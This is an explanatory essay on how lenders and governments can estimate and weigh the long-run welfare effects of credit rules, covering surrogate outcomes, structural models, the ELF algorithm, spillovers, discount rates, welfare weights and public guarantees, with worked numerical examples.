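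Online platforms have the most experience with estimating long-run effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts who met to discuss how companies judge these effects from short experiments. Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But when Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and low-quality pages for some users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

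Reversals like the one Gathergood and colleagues found for British payday loans may be more common in lending, because borrowers get the money first and repay it later. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, which researchers also need to check whether a surrogate works. Lenders have very few such experiments to learn from.

### Structural models and simulations

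A structural model uses equations to represent how borrowers and lenders make decisions. Researchers fit the unknown values in the equations to real data, then change the lending rule and calculate the results. Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lenders works this way. A simulation can use similar equations, but its designers may set some of the values themselves, as they did in Eutopia. Both methods can estimate the effects of untried rules over decades, which no experiment can do quickly.

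The results depend on the assumed effects of a default and a refusal, and an experiment at one cut-off can't separate the two effects. Suppose loans are approved at random for applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying, and a loan leaves their average credit score 18.75 points higher than a refusal does. Repaying is known to raise the score by 75 points. In Model A, a default lowers the score by 150 points and a refusal has no effect. In Model B, a default lowers it by 350 points and a refusal lowers it by 50. Both models fit the experimental result exactly.

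| Chance of repaying | Effect of a loan compared with a refusal, Model A | Effect of a loan compared with a refusal, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −15 points | −45 points |
| 0.75 | +18.75 points | +18.75 points |
| 0.90 | +52.5 points | +82.5 points |

If the lender expands to riskier applicants, Model B predicts three times as much harm as Model A. Model B also predicts that a repeatedly refused applicant will keep losing points, while Model A predicts that the applicant's score will stay the same. Their predictions therefore move further apart with each round. A second experiment, on applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying, would show which model is more accurate. Without that experiment, researchers should at least report the results under both models.

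Creager and colleagues recommend drawing models like these as causal diagrams, in which each arrow represents an assumed effect of one variable on another. Regulators and others without technical training can then see and question the model's assumptions, and researchers can change one assumption at a time and rerun the simulation.

### A rule that has to pass a test for harm

If a lender has records of how past applicants fared, it may be able to test a new rule without modelling how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for this called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). The user chooses a measure of later well-being, such as savings after two years, and a minimum average for a group, such as its average under the old rule. The user also sets a limit δ on the probability that ELF returns a rule under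 which the group's average falls below this minimum.

ELF trains a new rule on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Since the test data come from the old rule, it reweights each person's outcome:

weighted outcome = (chance that the new rule makes the same decision / chance that the old rule made it) × observed outcome.

Suppose the old rule approved 20% of a group at random, and the new rule would approve 80%. Two years later, average savings are $3,000 among approved applicants and $2,000 among refused ones, so the average under the old rule is $2,200. ELF multiplies each approved applicant's savings by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each refused applicant's by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average of these weighted savings, $2,800, is the estimate for the new rule.

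ELF then calculates how low the true average could plausibly be. If δ is 10% and savings have a standard deviation of $2,000 among both approved and refused applicants, a test on 100 people gives a lower limit of about $2,050. This is below $2,200, so ELF returns "No Solution Found". With 1,000 people, the limit rises to about $2,560, so ELF returns the new rule.

The method requires the old rule to have had some chance of making every decision the new rule might make, which is a serious limitation for lenders. A lender with a strict cut-off has never approved anyone below it, so it has no outcomes to reweight for those applicants. It would first need to approve some of them at random. The guarantee also assumes that loans still affect people as they did when the lender collected the data, and measuring a ten-year outcome requires loans that are at least ten years old.

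Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, using a later outcome that they generated with a formula. In 500 trials of their main experiment, ELF never returned a rule that violated the limits for Black or white youth. Methods designed to satisfy criteria such as demographic parity or equal opportunity always violated the limit for Black youth. With 1,000 records, ELF's rules were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but the gap narrowed with more data. With about 4,100 records, ELF returned a rule 91% of the time.

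In the formula, however, a favourable prediction always improved the later outcome, even if it was wrong. In lending, this would mean that loans help people who default as much as people who repay. The experiment therefore shows that the statistical guarantee works, but it is weak evidence of how often ELF would find an acceptable rule for real loans. If ELF returns "No Solution Found", the lender also keeps its old rule, which may be harmful.

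### Effects on people outside the experiment

ELF's reweighting and ordinary random approval both assume that a loan to one person has the same effect no matter how many other people get one. This assumption is reasonable for a small trial but can be badly wrong for a rule that covers a whole market.

A lender's trial that compares 50 extra approved buyers in a large city with refused applicants would not measure how looser lending affects house prices, for example, because 50 buyers hardly move prices. If every lender lowers its cut-off and prices rise by 5%, a $200,000 home costs $10,000 more. The new borrowers then gain less than the trial's estimate, buyers who would have qualified anyway pay more, and existing owners gain.

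The effect of a lending rule also depends on what other lenders do. Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and 60% of the people whom one lender refuses get an equally good loan elsewhere. A refusal by that lender then costs an applicant $400 on average. If every lender adopts the same rule, refused applicants can't get the loan elsewhere, and a refusal costs the full $1,000. A trial at one lender can therefore make a strict rule look much less harmful than it would be if every lender used it.

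Researchers can measure some of the long-run effects of a lending rule by randomising whole towns as well as individuals, much as Cai and Szeidl did with Chinese markets. For example, a lender could approve none of the marginal applicants in some towns, half in others and all in the rest.

| Share of marginal applicants approved in the town | Later income of those approved | Later income of those refused |
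|---|---|---|
| None | – | $20,000 |
| Half, at random | $21,000 | $19,600 |
| All | $20,500 | – |

An ordinary trial in the middle group of towns would show a gain of $1,400. But $400 of that comes from a loss to refused applicants, perhaps because the borrowers took their customers. Lending to everyone raises average income by only $500.

Designs like this need far more people, because neighbours share a local economy. If a trial has 8,000 applicants, 200 in each of 40 towns, and differences between towns account for 5% of the variation in income, it provides about as much information as a trial of 730 unrelated people. That is fewer than the South African experiment had, and far too few to detect a modest effect on wealth.

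A national change in lending can alter interest rates everywhere, which leaves no unaffected towns for comparison. Researchers then have to rely on structural models, but they can still use town-level experiments to estimate some of the values they would otherwise have to assume, such as how much local wages and prices respond to extra credit.

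## How should long-run gains be weighed against short-run losses?

Even a perfect estimate of how a loan affects borrowers would not settle whether the loan is worth making. The lender's loss usually comes first, the gain arrives over years, and some borrowers end up worse off while others do better. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how long the gain lasts, and partly on values, such as how much weight to give the people who default.

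### One loan, worked through

Suppose a lender earns $250 on a $1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $1,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8, so it loses $62.50 on average by lending to an applicant with a 0.75 chance. Borrowers who repay are $100 a year better off, after making their repayments. Those who default lose $300 once, at the start.

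At a discount rate of 5%, $100 in a year's time counts as about $95 today. If A is the value today of $1 a year for as long as the benefit lasts, the borrower's expected gain is

0.75 × $100 × A − 0.25 × $300.

| How long the benefit lasts | Borrower's expected gain | Borrower and lender together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −$4 | −$66 |
| 2 years | +$64 | +$2 |
| 5 years | +$250 | +$187 |
| 10 years | +$504 | +$442 |

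The loan becomes worthwhile at about two years. That is awkward, because many loan trials stop at or before that point.

The harm of default matters much less if the loan's benefits last. With five years of gains, a default would have to cost the borrower about $1,050 instead of $300 for the borrower and lender together to lose money. With one year of gains, they come out ahead only if a default costs the borrower less than $36.

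### How much is a later dollar worth?

Governments set official discount rates for this kind of sum. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the formula behind the British one:

r = δ + μg + L.

Here δ is plain impatience (0.5%), g is the expected growth of consumption per person (2%), and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer (1). L (1%) mostly allows for disasters that would wipe out the benefit. The total is 3.5%, which HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* applies to the first 30 years.

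American discount rates have varied more widely. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the White House budget office's 2023 guidance on regulations used 2%. The Trump administration revoked that guidance and brought back the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Vought's (2025) *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* likewise replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* now uses 7% to compare the costs and savings of regulations.

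The next table gives the combined gain to borrower and lender at these rates. In the last column, the five years of benefits begin twenty years later, as they might if the loan mainly helped the borrower's child.

| Discount rate | Benefits in years 1 to 5 | Benefits in years 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$216 | +$100 |
| 3.5% | +$201 | +$33 |
| 5% | +$187 | −$15 |
| 7% | +$170 | −$58 |

The discount rate hardly matters when a loan's benefits start soon, because it would have to exceed 46% a year to change the verdict. But it can change the verdict when the benefits go to the next generation, and the same loan then passes at the 2023 US rate and fails at 7%.

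More than half of the British discount rate comes from the assumption that people will be richer later. If a group's income is likely to stay the same, that part shouldn't apply to its members, and the rate falls to 1.5%. Long-run gains to families stuck in poverty should therefore be discounted less than long-run gains in general.

### Whose dollar counts for more?

The idea behind μ also gives a formula for welfare weights:

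weight = (reference consumption / person's consumption)^μ.

Small differences in μ greatly change how much a dollar counts for poorer people. For somebody who lives on half the reference amount, a dollar counts twice as much if μ is 1 and eight times as much if μ is 3. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses 3 and puts the standard range at 2 to 4.

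Counting a dollar to any borrower for more than a dollar to the lender's owners changes the verdict only when borrowers gain something, but less than the lender loses. The loan with five years of gains already passes with equal weights. With only one year of gains, the borrower loses too, so the loan fails at any positive weight. The weight does matter for the loan that helps the next generation. At a 5% discount rate, that loan passes if a borrower's dollar counts 1.32 times as much as the owners', and at 7% only if it counts about 14 times as much.

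Differences among the borrowers can matter more. People who default are often poorer than people who repay. If a dollar counts more than 3.5 times as much for a defaulter as for a repayer or the lender's owners, the losses outweigh the gains even for the five-year loan. With μ at 1, this happens if defaulters live on less than 29% of what repayers do. With μ at 3, it happens if they live on less than about two thirds. A strong enough concern for the poorest borrowers is then a reason to refuse credit, although people usually cite concern for the poor as a reason to make it easier to get.

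### Total welfare, the worst off and equality

Suppose the lender makes 100 of these loans, and we count five years of benefits. About 75 borrowers repay and gain $433 each, 25 default and lose $300 each, and the lender loses $6,250. Total welfare rises by about $18,700, so a planner who adds up dollars would approve the loans.

For a planner who gives priority to the worst off, whether the loans help depends on who counts as worst off. If it is a group that lenders usually refuse, the loans help, since the group gains an average of $250 per person. But the loans hurt the individuals who end up poorest, because 25 people who started level with the others are now $300 poorer. The "Rawlsian" measure that Valdrighi and colleagues use treats the worst off as a group that is usually refused. It counts refusals, so a default never makes it worse.

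A planner can take a middle course between averaging over everyone and considering only the very poorest by averaging over some worst-off share of people. If the 100 borrowers all started equal, a planner who averaged over the bottom half would find a gain of about $66 and approve, while one who averaged over the bottom 42% or less would refuse.

*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) develops methods for choosing rules that guard against bad outcomes. In data on US college attendance, guarding against bad outcomes shifted places towards people with lower expected welfare, without any explicit weights for poverty. In data from a job-training programme, it did not change who should get a place.

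Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without a loan, so Burgh and Melo's method uses average outcomes for people who share the same recorded characteristics. All 100 borrowers in this example have the same characteristics and an average gain of $250, so the method would treat each of them as gaining $250, including the 25 who default. It protects types of people who do badly on average, but not individuals who do badly when their type does well. Burgh and Melo prove that welfare calculated this way is an upper limit on true welfare.

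Equality of outcomes is harder to use on its own. If the 100 borrowers make up a poorer group, the loans narrow its gap with a richer group by $250 per person but open a $733 gap within it between those who repay and those who default. Taking $250 from everyone in the richer group would narrow the gap between the groups by the same amount. A planner who cares about equality therefore needs a second criterion to rule out changes that help nobody.

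### Benefit per public dollar

If the government pays, it also has to consider how else it could spend the money. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) compares 133 US policies using the ratio of what recipients would be willing to pay for a policy to its net cost to the government, including later changes in tax receipts and benefit payments. A cash transfer that changes nobody's behaviour has a ratio of 1.

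In the example, a subsidy of $62.50 brings the borrower a gain of $250, a ratio of 4. Later effects on the budget can change that a lot:

- If each repayer also pays $10 a year more in tax for five years, the net cost falls to about $30 and the ratio rises to 8.3.
- If they pay $20 more, the extra tax exceeds the subsidy. The policy then pays for itself, and Hendren and Sprung-Keyser call the ratio infinite.
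- If three out of four subsidised loans would have gone ahead anyway, then without any extra tax each new loan costs the public $250. The ratio drops to 1, no better than cash, and most of the money becomes profit for the lender.

Among the policies studied, direct spending on the health and education of low-income children did best, with an average ratio above 5. Most policies for adults scored between 0.5 and 2. A ratio of 4 would be very high for a programme aimed at adults, which is a reason to check the assumptions behind it. The estimates were most sensitive to long-run earnings, the outcome that lending studies most often lack.

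Willingness to pay can also be a misleading measure of a loan's value. An over-optimistic applicant will pay for a loan that leaves them poorer, so a planner should use the measured effect on borrowers where there is one. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser had a related problem with 27 trials of welfare reform, which randomised more than 100,000 families. The reforms added services and cut benefits at the same time, and nobody had established whether families were better or worse off as a result, so Hendren and Sprung-Keyser could not calculate a reliable ratio for any of the reforms.

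### How far to lower the cut-off

So far every applicant has had the same chance of repaying. When the chances differ, the lender gives up more and the borrower gains less as the chance of repaying falls.

| Chance of repaying | Lender's loss | Borrower's gain over five years | Gain per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | $12.50 | $279 | 22 |
| 0.75 | $62.50 | $250 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | $125 | $213 | 1.7 |
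| 0.65 | $187.50 | $176 | 0.9 |
| 0.60 | $250 | $140 | 0.6 |

The best cut-off is about 0.66 if a dollar to the borrower counts the same as a dollar to the lender, and about 0.59 if it counts double. If only one year of benefits is included, the best cut-off is 0.79, just below the lender's own, because borrowers themselves start to lose below 0.76.

Plotting total welfare against profit for every possible cut-off gives a frontier like the one between profit and fairness. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* proves that such frontiers always show diminishing returns. The researchers illustrate this with about 40,000 YouTube videos, trading viewers' engagement against quality. Near the point of maximum engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further along the frontier, a 5.2% loss of engagement raised quality by another 0.3%. A lender that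 has never considered borrowers' welfare is at the maximum-profit end of its frontier, so the first profit it gives up should raise welfare the most.

That holds only if the lender can predict welfare reasonably well. In another test, about which shellfish to harvest, models trained on just 16 examples predicted welfare so badly that giving their predictions any weight reduced welfare. With 33 examples, there was already a useful trade-off.

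They also show that a lender under a fairness constraint implicitly uses welfare weights. Requiring nearly equal approval rates is equivalent to placing a positive value on every approval in the disadvantaged group and a negative value on every approval in the other, regardless of whether the loan helps the borrower. Stating the weights explicitly at least lets people debate them.

### Choosing a rule by its results

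A lender with experimental data can list the rules it is allowed to use, estimate the welfare each would have produced, and choose the one with the highest estimate, without first predicting each applicant's gain. *Who Should Be Treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) analyzes how well this method performs. Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate each rule's welfare by reweighting the outcomes of past decisions, as the ELF algorithm does.

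Suppose a trial finds that loans to 100 people with repayment chances between 0.7 and 0.8 lose $2,000 in total, after counting the lender's costs, while loans to 100 people between 0.6 and 0.7 gain $9,000 because these borrowers have better uses for the money. A rule that could pick out the second group would gain $9,000. If the law or the lender's systems allow only a single cut-off, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 would gain $7,000. A lender that looked only at applicants just under 0.8 would see a loss, keep the cut-off there, and miss that gain.

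Kitagawa and Tetenov account for a fixed number of places or a ban on certain inputs by excluding rules that violate these limits. To reflect concern for the poor, the planner replaces each person's wealth with a measure that rises more slowly as wealth grows. The expected shortfall relative to the best permitted rule shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate without further assumptions.

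### Need or impact?

The people who need money most are not always the ones who can do the most with it. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict in a cash transfer programme in rural Kenya. They used machine learning to predict how poor each household would be without a transfer and how much it would gain from one.

In a 2022 version of the paper covering 4,749 households, Haushofer and colleagues compared the half they predicted to be poorest with the half they predicted would gain most from the transfer. Without it, consumption per person was 45% lower in the first group, but the transfer raised consumption 64% more in the second. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain most, while those headed by the young or the old tended to be poorest. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also gained more,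 which suggests that credit constraints had been holding them back.

The published version concludes that choosing households only by how poor they are is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. This result comes from one programme in one place, and it depends on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, the poorest households seemed to gain more.

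The conflict is probably sharper with loans than with cash grants, because a poor household that can't use the money productively still keeps a grant but ends up in debt with a loan. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government with several programmes could aim one at impact and another at need. Loans suit the programme aimed at impact, and grants suit the one aimed at need.

### Better prediction or more loans?

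A programme can spend its budget on reaching more people or on choosing them better. Suppose a check costs $13 and splits applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying into two equal groups, one with a 0.82 chance and the other with a 0.68 chance. The lender would earn $25 on each applicant in the first group, which averages $12.50 per check, so the lender itself wouldn't pay for the check.

A government with $6,250 could subsidise 100 loans without checking the applicants, and borrowers would gain about $25,000 in total. Or it could pay for 480 checks, which would identify 240 people to whom the lender would lend without a subsidy, and they would gain about $72,000. But the second option needs 480 applicants. If there are only 100, checking them all and spending the rest of the money on subsidies for the riskier half produces a gain of about $21,600, which is less than subsidising everybody.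 In that case, part of the value of the checks goes to the lender, because it keeps the profit on the safer half.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied an example of this choice using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. A hypothetical programme spends $13 per household on a short questionnaire and pays $100 to households whose answers suggest they are poor. In a typical programme, about 20% of households have answered the questionnaire and 5% get the money.

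When the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this balance was about right, and a growing budget should have paid for more of both. The researchers then set μ to 3 in the formula, keeping the same data and costs, so that it mattered how poor each household was. With this setting, the programme should have moved money from transfers to questionnaires, and a new programme should have spent much of its initial budget on data. A lending programme that judges its success by the number of approvals will similarly tend to spend too little on finding out who gains.

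More data does not always help much, though. In German records of job seekers, most of the benefit of prediction came from people's past dealings with the employment agency, and other information added little.

### Who should bear the loss?

Three policies would get the lender to make the 100 loans discussed earlier, each with a 0.75 chance of being repaid. The government could order the lender to lower its cut-off, pay it $62.50 per loan, or guarantee a quarter of its loss on each default. Each policy costs $6,250 on average. The policies differ when more borrowers default than expected, for example in a recession in which 40 default instead of 25.

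| Policy | Who pays if 25 default | Who pays if 40 default |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | Lender, $6,250 | Lender, $25,000 |
| Subsidy | Public, $6,250 | Public, $6,250; lender, $18,750 |
| Guarantee | Public, $6,250 | Public, $10,000; lender, $15,000 |
| Cash grant of $62.50 each, no loans | Public, $6,250 | Not applicable |

The lender may recover its share from other customers, so an order to lower the cut-off can work like a hidden tax on them. A subsidy has a predictable cost to the public and leaves the lender with a strong reason to screen. A guarantee shares the risk, which helps if lenders are staying away because they fear a bad year, but it weakens screening. None of the three protects borrowers from losing $300 when they default. Only the grant makes nobody but taxpayers worse off, though $62.50 won't buy what a $1,000 loan would have bought.

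Because defaults cluster in recessions, the average cost of a guarantee may understate the burden on taxpayers. *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, from the US Congressional Budget Office, finds that $1.9 trillion of planned federal loans and guarantees would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under the standard budget method, which discounts at the government's own borrowing rate. They would cost $51.9 billion if the estimate included what private investors would charge for bearing the risk of a downturn.

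Supporters of the standard method say the government will never spend the extra amount, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* explains, while critics reply that taxpayers bear the risk. The first view is reasonable for a budget, but the second is better for judging welfare, since taxpayers have to cover the losses when they can least afford to. If including the risk raised the $6,250 cost by half, the benefit per public dollar in the example would fall from 4 to about 2.7.

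### Why not leave it to taxes?

Many economists would say that lenders shouldn't weigh welfare gains and losses at all, because lenders are good at judging repayment but bad at judging need. On this view, lenders should maximise profit and the government should help poor people through taxes and benefits. That help would also reach people who don't want to borrow.

The objection holds for loans that cost the lender more than the borrower gains. At a 0.6 chance of repaying, the lender loses $250 and the borrower gains $140, so giving the borrower $250 would be better. The objection is also a good argument for paying through the public budget, where voters can see the cost, instead of through the lender's other customers.

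But at a 0.75 chance of repayment, the loan costs the lender $62.50 and gains the borrower $250. The lender turns down this worthwhile investment because the benefit goes to the borrower. Giving the borrower $62.50 instead can't produce the same gain if the borrower is credit-constrained and needs $1,000 at once.

Taxes and transfers also have costs. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's ratios for tax credits and cash welfare for low-income households range from below zero to 1.20, partly because some recipients work less. Their estimates for cuts in top tax rates start at 1.16, which implies that raising a dollar from high earners costs them at least $1.16, though these estimates are very uncertain.

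On this basis, lending should stop and cash transfers should begin at the repayment chance where a dollar lost on a loan does no more good than a dollar of cash. That cut-off is about 0.66 if a dollar of cash is worth a dollar to the people who get it, 0.63 if it is worth only 80 cents to them, and 0.67 if it is worth $1.20. So people who disagree about how well transfers work could still agree on roughly the same cut-off, provided they agree that the benefits of the loan last five years. If the benefits last only one year, the cut-off is close to the lender's own and the objection is almost entirely right.

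The argument also assumes that the government actually makes the transfers. A borrower whom a lender turns down today gains nothing from a benefit that a legislature could pass but hasn't.
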